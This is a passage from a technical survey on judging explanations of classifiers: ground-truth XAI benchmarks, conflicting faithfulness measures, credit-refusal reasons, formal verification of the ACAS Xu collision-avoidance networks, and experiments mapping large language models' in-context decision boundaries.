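Scoring such explanations requires a definition of the correct one. In *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth*, Riccardo Guidotti (2021) generated classifiers together with their correct explanations. Some of these classifiers use a random formula, which can include sines and cosines. According to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023), the generator gets the correct importances for these by looking for the point on the decision boundary closest to the input and calculating the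 formula's slope in each feature there. For (0.9, 0.1) in the circle, that point is about (0.994, 0.110), and the slopes again have a ratio of nine to one. Guidotti also generated classifiers based on logical rules, and others for images and text.

*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses these classifiers to compare LIME and SHAP with its own method, ILLUME, which trains one network to produce a linear description for each input. For each number of features tested, the team explained 2,048 inputs to each of five formula-based classifiers. The score is the cosine of the angle between an explanation and the correct one, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

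| Relevant features | Irrelevant features | LIME | SHAP | ILLUME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 0.588 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.476 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.181 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.133 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.077 |

Random importances would score zero on average, so with 16 or more features SHAP was hardly better than guessing and LIME only slightly better. The explainers were run on the known classifier itself, so training errors cannot have caused the low scores.

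Part of the shortfall may come from how a correct explanation is defined. For the point (0.9, 0.1) in the circle, exact SHAP values score 0.995 with the centre as reference and −0.30 with the corner (1, 1). The correct answer here is a slope at the boundary, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the classifier's outputs at the point and at the reference among the features. A low score therefore shows that a method is a poor guide to those slopes, but not that its calculation is wrong.

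The built-in "correct" answer for an input can also depend on which other inputs are in its batch. The software library teex includes a version of Guidotti's generator that rescales each feature's importance relative to the rest of the batch. In teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, the "correct" importance of one input's fourth feature is −0.30 in a batch of 100, −1 in a batch of ten, and 1 when the input is alone.

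### When a trained network comes between the rule and the explanation

In many benchmarks, researchers generate data from a known rule, train a network on the data, and score explanations of the network against the rule. This implicitly assumes that the network learned the rule. If it did not, a low score could be due to either the explainer or the network, an ambiguity Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem.

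The benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) includes data in separate clusters, with different features relevant in each. Akhavan Rahnama trained a network on such data and found that it separated one cluster from its neighbours using a feature that was supposed to be irrelevant there. An explainer that correctly reported the network's use of this feature would get a lower score.

A network can also classify better by using a feature that reveals nothing about the label by itself. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, x₁ = a + b, and another records only the noise, x₂ = b. The label depends on whether a is positive, and a and b are independent. A network that classifies by the sign of x₁ − x₂ is always right and gives both sensors equal weight, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting the label. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) describes giving importance to pure suppressors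 as undesirable and cites earlier work in which popular methods did so even for linear classifiers. Giving x₂ importance may be an error as a description of the data, but it correctly describes this network.

*Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) offers some evidence that badly trained classifiers lower the explainers' scores. The classifier's performance correlated with SHAP's accuracy at 0.62 and with LIME's at 0.46. But both the classifiers and the explanations were worse on more complex tasks, so complexity could also have affected the explainers directly.

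One solution is to take the correct explanation from the trained network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which Guidotti co-wrote, does this for a network with three inputs, each a multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1. The labelling rule is

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

The correct importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature falls by 0.01, which is well defined even where the network departs from the rule. The score measures the overlap between the correct importances and those the explanation gives, where 1 is a perfect match.

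| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope in each feature) | 0.980 |
| LORE (rules fitted near the input) | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient had an advantage because the effect of a very small step is almost the same as a slope. The team set up most of the other methods to compare the input with zero, which is usually a much larger change. Gradient methods had a similar advantage in OpenXAI's test on logistic regression, a linear classifier. The correct importances there are the classifier's weights, which are also its slopes, and two gradient methods scored a perfect 1.000.

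The 2026 benchmark also includes silhouettes of birds, from which the team removed parts such as the beak or tail to measure how much each mattered. On these pictures, LIME had the lowest overlap of six methods but came first on a measure of how well each method separates important pixels from unimportant ones. The ranking therefore depends on the measure used, even when everyone agrees on the correct explanation.

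### Why measures of faithfulness conflict

Most classifiers come with no correct explanation, so researchers test explanations by changing the input and recording how the score changes. For example, the rule OR, "at least one of the two inputs is 1", gives 1 at the input (1, 1). If we set the second feature to 0, the answer is still 1, so the first feature is enough alone. If we instead set the first to 0, the answer is also 1, so removing the first feature changes nothing. For AND at (1, 1), neither feature is enough alone, and removing either one changes the answer.

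*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures. Let s be the score for the predicted class, x the input, and R the set of features the explanation marks as important.

- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(x with R removed). Higher is better.
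- **Infidelity** is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is the list of importances and I is a random change to the input. Lower is better.

For OR at (1, 1), the explanation "the first feature" has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible value for this rule, and a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst. An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes are made to the input. If each change removes one feature, the classifier's output never falls, so the best importances are (0, 0). If every change removes both features, SHAP's values of (½, ½) are perfect, as is any other pair that adds up to 1. If removing the first, the second or both is equally likely, the best importances are (⅓, ⅓).

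Shanklin and colleagues prove with a single example that any two of the three measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. The example has four features, each present or absent, and the score is 20 when all are present. Removing the first feature alone lowers the score by 12, the second by 3, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1. Each explanation names the two features it rates most important.

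| Importances | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the classifier's score is only 1 when it has just features 1 and 2. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the example does not rely on a strange classifier. It shows that the two measures can conflict, but not how often they do in practice.

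### Choosing a measure for credit refusals

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the demand for a faithful explanation is incomplete until someone specifies how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which changed inputs to test, and how to combine the results. They propose justifying these choices by the setting, which includes the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

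A US law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, using an approved applicant as the reference. A refusal notice should show where the application fell short, which favours using an applicant just past the approval threshold over one with an excellent record. The researchers' method allows this choice, although their published example uses an applicant with a generally stronger profile.

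Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

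Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail for an OR rule. If an applicant has two faults and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both faults score zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases. They argue that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking should explain why dividing joint effects among the factors matters more in this setting than helping applicants find errors.

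### What importances cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that, for some methods, someone who sees only the importances may do no better than random guessing at questions about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the importances add up to the difference between the input's score and a reference or average score. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, it explains each function separately. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

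An example with one feature shows why. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1. One model computes f(x) = x. Another rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both scores go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an importance of 1 for both. But a small increase in x from the input raises the first model's score and lowers the second's, so inferring the direction of the change from the importance alone gives the wrong answer for one of them. Adding functions of other features to the models doesn't fix this, because linearity keeps the importance of x the same.

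The theorems depend on the assumption that the model class is rich. If we knew the model was linear, the importance and the reference together would give the slope exactly. The theorems do not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and gives the local slope directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to find out.

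Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, apply a similar idea to explanations that language models write about game-playing networks. Their method splits a draft explanation into separate claims, edits the state of the game, and runs the network to see whether each claim holds. To score the final explanation, the team has another language model derive five predictions from it and compares these with the network's moves. With claim checking, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. They also warn that in tests on familiar tables of data, a language model may predict a classifier's answers from general knowledge of the task, so an explanation could score well without containing any information about the classifier.

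## Collision-avoidance networks compared with the table they replace

Testing a network on chosen inputs can refute a claim about it but cannot prove the claim for untested inputs. This matters for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice comes from a very large table, which researchers have compressed into 45 small neural networks. The table is the labelling rule for these networks, and engineers built it for a practical task, not to test explanations.

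### Seven measurements and five advisories

The system describes an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, by seven quantities:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
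- the previous advisory

It responds with one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The others are weak left and weak right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right, at 3 degrees per second.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table that holds a score for each advisory in 120 million combinations of these quantities. The table takes up over 2 GB, which is too much for the older computers on certified aircraft. The team considered anything under 120 MB small enough for those computers.

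A single large network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to run as the table. The team therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs the five scores. The public networks used in later studies have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, while Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45.

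In the public networks, the advice is the option with the lowest score. If the scores are 12 for clear of conflict, 9 for weak left, 11 for weak right, 4 for strong left and 7 for strong right, the advice is strong left. The decision boundary is where the two lowest scores are equal.

### How closely the networks follow the table

A network can approximate the scores well and still give the wrong advice. Suppose the two best advisories score 4.0 and 4.2 in the table, and the network gives them 4.15 and 4.05. Each score is off by only 0.15, but the order is reversed. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the training penalty for errors that make the best advisory look worse or the others look better. The network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories with ordinary squared error, and 90–94% with the modified error. Over all states, the large network's advice differed from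 the table's in 2.02% of cases, compared with over 6% for decision trees of up to 100 MB.

The public networks seem to match the table much less often when it calls for a turn. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with the table. The networks matched it on 92–99% of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of those where it gives a turn. "Clear of conflict" covers a large part of the table, so a single overall percentage would hide much of this difference.

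Some of the mismatch may come from the use of different versions of the table. Boniol and colleagues used nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, while Julian and colleagues had 120 million in total. If the public networks were trained on an earlier version, some of their apparent errors are differences between the two tables.

Julian and colleagues also compared the networks with the table by plotting their advisory regions. Each plot has the aircraft at the centre, and the colour of each point around it shows the advisory for an intruder there. The speeds and other inputs are fixed, so each plot is a slice through the input space and has the same limits as the slices through image classifiers. The network's regions had roughly the same shapes as the table's but smoother edges, because the table-based system uses the nearest entry and so jumps from one entry to the next.

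A similar plot, of the score for "clear of conflict", showed a systematic error. The table penalises this advisory if the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight courses. The penalty starts abruptly, so the bad scores form a sharp-edged band. The network reproduced this band poorly and made large errors throughout the plot. The team removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it separately with a short formula, which improved the fit even at close range.

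These errors affected safety. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, there were 1.472 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters with the table and 1.846 with the first set of small networks. Removing the penalty from the training data lowered the networks' rate to 1.564, and a further change to the training lowered it to 1.451.

The final difference from the table is small enough to be due to chance, but a network that disagrees with the table can do better in individual encounters. In one simulation, the networks gave an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. Julian and colleagues attribute such cases to the networks' smoother interpolation between table entries.

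### Every change of advice along a line

A coloured grid can miss regions between its points. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) avoids this problem for inputs along a line. Its method, ExactLine, goes through the network layer by layer and cuts a line segment wherever a neuron switches on or off, as SplineCam does with a polygon. One can then calculate where the two lowest scores are equal in each piece.

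The worked example has a layer with two neurons. Before the ReLU, the first neuron's value goes from −1 to 2 along the line, and the second's goes from 4 to −2. They cross zero one third and two thirds of the way along, which divides the line into three pieces. If the two outputs were the scores of two advisories and the lower score were chosen, the first advisory would be chosen until five ninths of the way along, where both scores are 2/3, and the second would be chosen after that.

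Finding the linear regions along a line is much easier than listing every linear region of the input space. ExactLine often does this in seconds for networks with over 60,000 neurons.

Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a line of head-on encounters at different distances and found a stretch where the network advises a strong left turn, inside a longer stretch where it advises a weak left. The sampled points had missed the strong-left stretch. By combining many lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where the network responds to an intruder on the left by advising a weak left turn, towards the intruder. They call this behavior unexpected and potentially dangerous, but they do not compare it with the table, so the network may have learned it from the table. A grid of lines can still miss a region that fits between them.

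### Proving a property for a whole box of inputs

Formal verification can cover ranges of all five inputs at once. It starts with a property, such as "never clear of conflict when the intruder is close and directly ahead". Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form as

(input constraints and network equations) ⇒ output constraints.

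A solver searches for an input that satisfies the left side of the property and violates the right. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds for every input in the box. A proven property is a partial explanation of the network that is completely faithful to its behaviour within the box.

The network equations are linear except for the ReLUs, and each ReLU has two linear cases, on and off. The XOR network that counts the ones shows how a proof by cases works. Its score is max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) − 0.5, where s is the sum of the inputs. Take the property "always class 1 when both inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7". Here s is between 0.6 and 1.4, so the first neuron is always on, but the second can be on or off:

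- If it is off, s is at most 1 and the score is s − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is on, s is at least 1 and the score is 1.5 − s, which is also at least 0.1.

The score is positive in both cases, so the property holds for every point in the box. If we extend the box down to 0.2, the solver can find the counterexample (0.2, 0.2), where the score is −0.1.

With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases by temporarily letting a neuron's input and output be inconsistent.

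In one small example, the solver checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To make the equations consistent again, it raises a hidden neuron's output to 0.5, then that neuron's input, then the input to the network. All the constraints now hold, so the answer is yes, and the solver has reached it without considering any cases separately.

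Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after five attempts to repair it. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, and splitting about 10% of them was often enough to settle the rest. With a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three of eight simple test problems about the ACAS Xu networks, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in under two minutes.

The team then tested ten properties of the networks:

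| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score is below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. In similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Never clear of conflict in two situations with an intruder directly ahead | 42 each | proved | 11 hours |
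| 5. Strong right for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 7. Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Clear of conflict or weak left when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | proved | 83 hours |

The researchers later judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a genuine error. The network disagreed with the table on that input, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

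Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to estimate the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For one input, they proved that the advice stays the same when each of the five quantities varies by up to 0.025 in the solver's units, and found that it can change when each varies by up to 0.05. The nearest boundary point is therefore between these two distances. A flat slice can only give an upper limit on the distance.

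A small weakness of these proofs is that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. The team monitored the rounding errors, but monitoring them does not strictly guarantee a correct result.

Solvers have since become much faster. Ren and colleagues report that an early successor, ReluVal, was about 200 times as fast as Reluplex on one class of properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current competition, which still includes the ten properties. Solvers have 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, whereas the original times ranged from seconds to days.

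The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds on the neurons' values and splits the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose. Its developers have also applied this approach to transformers. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Larger networks remain difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 questions about image classifiers undecided after 1,000 seconds each, even though the classifiers' training was meant to make them robust and easier to verify. Solvers can also be wrong, so the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Some of its tasks have answers known in advance, which can expose a false proof.

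### Good decisions and safe flights

A proof that the network advises a turn does not show that the turn will avoid a collision. The system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the inputs to the next decision, so a safety check has to analyse the aircraft's motion and the networks together.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) make assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They define a near-collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

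Their method works backwards from near-collisions:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points. Keep the states where the networks give the advice that leads to the near-collision.
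4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are far enough apart for the encounter to begin.
5. If there is a complete path, replay it with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the replay is safe, use a finer grid and try again.

This method usually found a near-collision with the original networks in less than a minute. In one encounter, a slow aircraft started to turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but too late. In a more troubling case, the intruder approached from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

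A third case may have a simple cause in how the inputs represent direction. The angle of an intruder almost directly behind the aircraft is close to 180 degrees on one side and close to −180 degrees on the other, so two nearby positions can be at opposite ends of the input range. In this encounter, the angle jumped from one end to the other and the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision.

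Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only for limited speeds. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and an intruder at any speed up to 1,200. Another covers only an aircraft at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. The method checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at over 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks, and the proof for fast aircraft doesn't rule this out.

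*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) had presented a method that covers every instant. Its test was much narrower. Both aircraft flew at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and each encounter began with them 8,000 feet apart.

Random simulation found far fewer dangerous cases than the backward search. For aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters. When vertical separation was decreasing, the average was 0.07. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, the fastest aircraft in a near-collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

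These results show that the networks can fail, but not that compression caused the failures. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the table, which also allowed near-collisions in Julian and colleagues' simulations. The table rounds its inputs too, so the same backward search should be possible for it.

### Storing the table without approximation

Boniol and colleagues avoid compression errors by storing the table's advice as binary decision diagrams. A diagram tests yes-or-no variables one at a time and merges any parts that would lead to the same results. For the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)", a full decision tree tests all three variables on every path and contains seven tests. A diagram can test y first and stop if it is false. Otherwise, it tests x, and then z only if x is false, so it contains three tests in all.

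For ACAS Xu, each question concerns one of 30 bits that give a state's position in the table. Neighbouring values differ by a single bit, which helps the diagram merge nearby states with the same advice. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one previous advisory, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The result gives the table's advice in every state. Each of the five diagrams takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for the corresponding table and about 0.5 MB for the networks. Together, the diagrams need about 12 MB, well below Julian and colleagues' limit. On a desktop computer, they took an average of 0.45 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.58 for the networks.

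However, the diagrams do not store the scores. ACAS Xu needs them to handle several intruders, because it combines the scores for each intruder before choosing an advisory. It also averages scores over several possible states when the sensors are uncertain. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the lowest score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

Diagrams also make it easy to check whether the table has a given property. One builds a second diagram, of the states that would violate the property, and looks for overlap with the first. When the team checked the ten Reluplex properties this way, four failed for at least some previous advisories. They conclude that researchers had proved properties of the networks that are false for the table.

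The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the team cannot have tested them in their original form. Katz and colleagues tested property 5 on only one network, and their test of property 7 timed out. But a property can describe the table's behavior poorly, so proving that a network satisfies it does not show that the network follows the table.

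Property 8 is a clearer case because the network is wrong by both the property and the table. The property holds throughout the table for a previous advisory of weak left, but Reluplex found an input where the network violates it.

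## Language models asked to classify points on a plane

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, which may be a word, part of a word or a number. It can also classify inputs without further training. If a prompt lists some inputs with their labels and ends with an unlabelled input, the model usually continues with a label. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay the same, so the decision regions depend on the prompt as well as on the network.

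### A grid of 2,500 prompts

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used this method to draw decision regions for models far too large for the exact methods. Their prompts contained pairs of whole numbers, each pair labelled "Foo" or "Bar", so 64 and 24 might be labelled "Bar". The points formed one of three patterns: clusters that a straight line can separate, a large circle of points around a smaller one, or two interlocking half-moons.

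Each prompt had between 8 and 256 examples, half from each class. The team repeated the prompt for every point on a 50 × 50 grid, changing only the last pair of numbers. For models with public weights, which had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, they compared the logits of the two labels. For GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used the label the model wrote. All these models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

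Accuracy on 100 separate test points rose with the number of examples. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, it rose about as fast as for two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a small neural network. But the regions the models assigned to each class stayed fragmented, with islands of one class inside the other, even on the task where a straight line can separate the classes. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but their boundaries were not clearly smoother, and GPT-4o's regions were also fragmented.

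A language model can classify test points accurately and still produce ragged regions because accuracy and regions are measured on different points. The test points came from the same clusters, circles or moons as the examples, while the grid covered the whole rectangle, including areas with no examples nearby. Similarly, the image classifiers agreed on 96% of test photographs but only 84% of points on a slice.

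The team also found ragged regions on six text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. In these tasks too, the model was classifying points on a plane, because the team first reduced each text to two coordinates and put only the coordinates in the prompt.

### What changed the regions

Llama 3 8B produced five different sets of decision regions when given the same 32 examples in five different orders. The label names also influenced its choice of class. Swapping "Foo" and "Bar" between the classes should have changed only the words in its answers, but it also changed the predicted class of some points.

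Numerical precision had a more limited effect. When Zhao and colleagues stored the weights of Llama 2 7B in 4 bits each instead of 8, some areas changed class, mainly where the model had given each label a probability of about 50%.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the 128 examples from a prompt did not make its decision regions smoother. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 different tasks of the same three kinds made them smoother when the training changed the attention layers or the token embeddings, but changing only the final layer helped much less. Keeping the main part of the network fixed and adding a new input layer that received the numbers directly, instead of as text, also made the regions smoother.

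A model fine-tuned only on straight-line tasks produced smoother regions on circles, moons and tasks with three or four classes. Small transformers (0.1 to 9.7 million parameters) trained from scratch on such tasks also produced smooth regions, and the smaller ones generalised better. The transformer design therefore does not inevitably produce ragged regions.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this exact experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) came closest in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty tasks with two inputs, including moons, circles, spirals, checkerboards and XOR. Each prompt contained 60 labelled points and asked for the classes of 100 points from a 20 × 20 grid. They asked about every grid point ten times, in differently shuffled batches, and kept the most common answer for each.

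They then compared the result with 252 versions of standard classifiers. The best match, a Gaussian process, agreed with the model on 91.6% of grid points. This method gives nearby examples more influence than distant ones. Copying the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%, which means it disagreed on about 36 of the 400 points per task. The Gaussian process and the model disagreed mostly near the boundaries. Methods based on distance were also the best matches for Qwen3-235B, another large model.

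"Copy the nearest example's label" is therefore a good short description of the model's behaviour on these tasks. Almost any sensible method gives similar regions for well-separated clusters, so it would be easier to judge how good the description is if we knew how often two standard classifiers agree with each other.

The experiment doesn't establish that newer models have smoother regions. A 20 × 20 grid can miss small fragments, and voting removes random ones. Classifying 100 points in one prompt may also make the answers more consistent with one another.

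The description also fails when there are more inputs, so a picture of a model's regions for two inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour with many. On ordinary tables of data, most with 4 to 60 columns, the best of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki also rewrote each point in their two-dimensional tasks as up to 64 numbers, all linear combinations of the original two. The points still lay on a plane, but Claude's accuracy fell rapidly as the number of columns grew, while that of the standard classifiers stayed level or improved.

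In a separate test, Claude had to state the rule behind its predictions, and the stated rule failed to match the data in 14 of 20 tasks. The test compared the stated rule with the labelling rule, not with Claude's own predictions, and in ten of the 14 tasks those predictions did not match the data either. The other four tasks are better evidence of unfaithful explanations, because Claude's predictions largely fitted the data but its stated rule did not.

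### Does a ragged picture mean a messy model?

Each picture in Zhao and colleagues' paper shows how a model classifies points under one prompt. Reordering the examples in the prompt changes the regions, so some fragments may result from the order rather than from a consistent way of handling those examples.

A majority vote over many orders of the examples could separate the effects of order from consistent features of the model's response. Suppose a model gives its usual class at each grid point 80% of the time, independently for each order. A single picture would then have about 500 unusual points out of 2,500, while a vote over 11 orders would leave about 29. Any larger fragments that remained would probably be consistent features. Zhao and colleagues did not try such a vote, and Garnelo and Czarnecki's vote varied the order of the questions but kept the examples fixed.

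Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ran a similar check on a different task in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They asked Llama 3.3 70B, in 50 different wordings, whether a person of a given age and education level earned more than $50,000. The prompt contained no labelled examples, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. So a language model can have a consistent boundary that doesn't depend much on the wording, at least on a familiar subject.

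The colours on a grid also don't show how close each decision was. A point where the labels have probabilities of 51% and 49% looks the same as one where they have 99% and 1%. Isolated dots in an area near 50% may only mean that the model has no clear preference there, but an island at 99% would be hard to dismiss as noise. Plotting the difference between the logits would distinguish these cases. Zhao and colleagues plotted probabilities for only some of their pictures.

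A finer grid would also help. If the coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 possible inputs, and a 50 × 50 grid covers a quarter of them. Querying the rest would show how the model classifies every point under that prompt, but not why the regions have the shapes they do.

Another possible cause is that the model reads numbers as text. A standard classifier receives 39 and 40 as nearby values, but a language model receives them as different tokens, or as strings of digits that differ in both places, and has to learn that they are close. The regions became smoother after the team added an input layer for raw numbers, which supports this explanation. However, they trained the new layer on the same kind of task, and training also helped models that still read text. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that rounding the numbers in their tables to fewer decimals had no effect,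 so the length of the numbers, at least, is probably not the problem.

Models that read coordinates as text can produce smooth regions rather than fragments. *how does a blind model see the earth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, maps many models' answers when asked whether a given latitude and longitude is on land or water. Each point had its own prompt, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere. A model with 7 billion parameters produced large, smooth blobs, and larger models produced recognisable coastlines. One map also had a cross where the latitude and longitude were the same number, which is clearly an effect of the text rather than geography.

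These maps show probabilities instead of classes, which makes them look smoother, and the models had probably read many coordinates in training. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that tokens alone explain the ragged regions. The pictures from 2024 are good evidence that those models responded inconsistently to small changes in such prompts, but they don't show how much the prompt, the number format or a lack of training on the task contributed.

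### Boundaries when the input is text

Most prompts are not points on a plane, and most answers are longer than one label. Liang and colleagues extend their definition of the decision boundary to such prompts by treating every possible output text as a class. They measure how far a prompt is from a tie between its two most likely outputs, y₁ and y₂, by the decision potential,

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))²,

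where the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the two likeliest outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the potential is about 0.08. If they have 0.7 and 0.01, it is about 18. The boundary is where the potential is zero.

With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, Qwen3 8B has about 10¹⁶⁹⁷⁹⁰ possible outputs and could have as many regions. The method therefore samples a limited number of outputs and compares the two most likely of these. With 10,000 samples, the error in the potential was below 64 about 90% of the time. An error of 64 is still large, since a potential of 64 means that one output is about 3,000 times as likely as the next. The method is better suited to showing broad differences in confidence than to locating ties.

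Text also lacks the continuity that made boundaries easy to draw in the plane, where a point can move by any distance and every path between two regions crosses a boundary. A prompt can only change by whole tokens, so replacing 39 with 40 may change the answer even though no prompt between them produces a tie. It is often more useful to look for pairs of similar prompts with different answers, but this requires deciding which prompts count as similar.

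*Stemma* (2026) uses a fixed set of multiple-choice questions and defines a region as all the questions for which a model chooses the same option. This avoids long outputs and distances between prompts. The paper compares two models' regions directly to investigate whether one model derives from the other.

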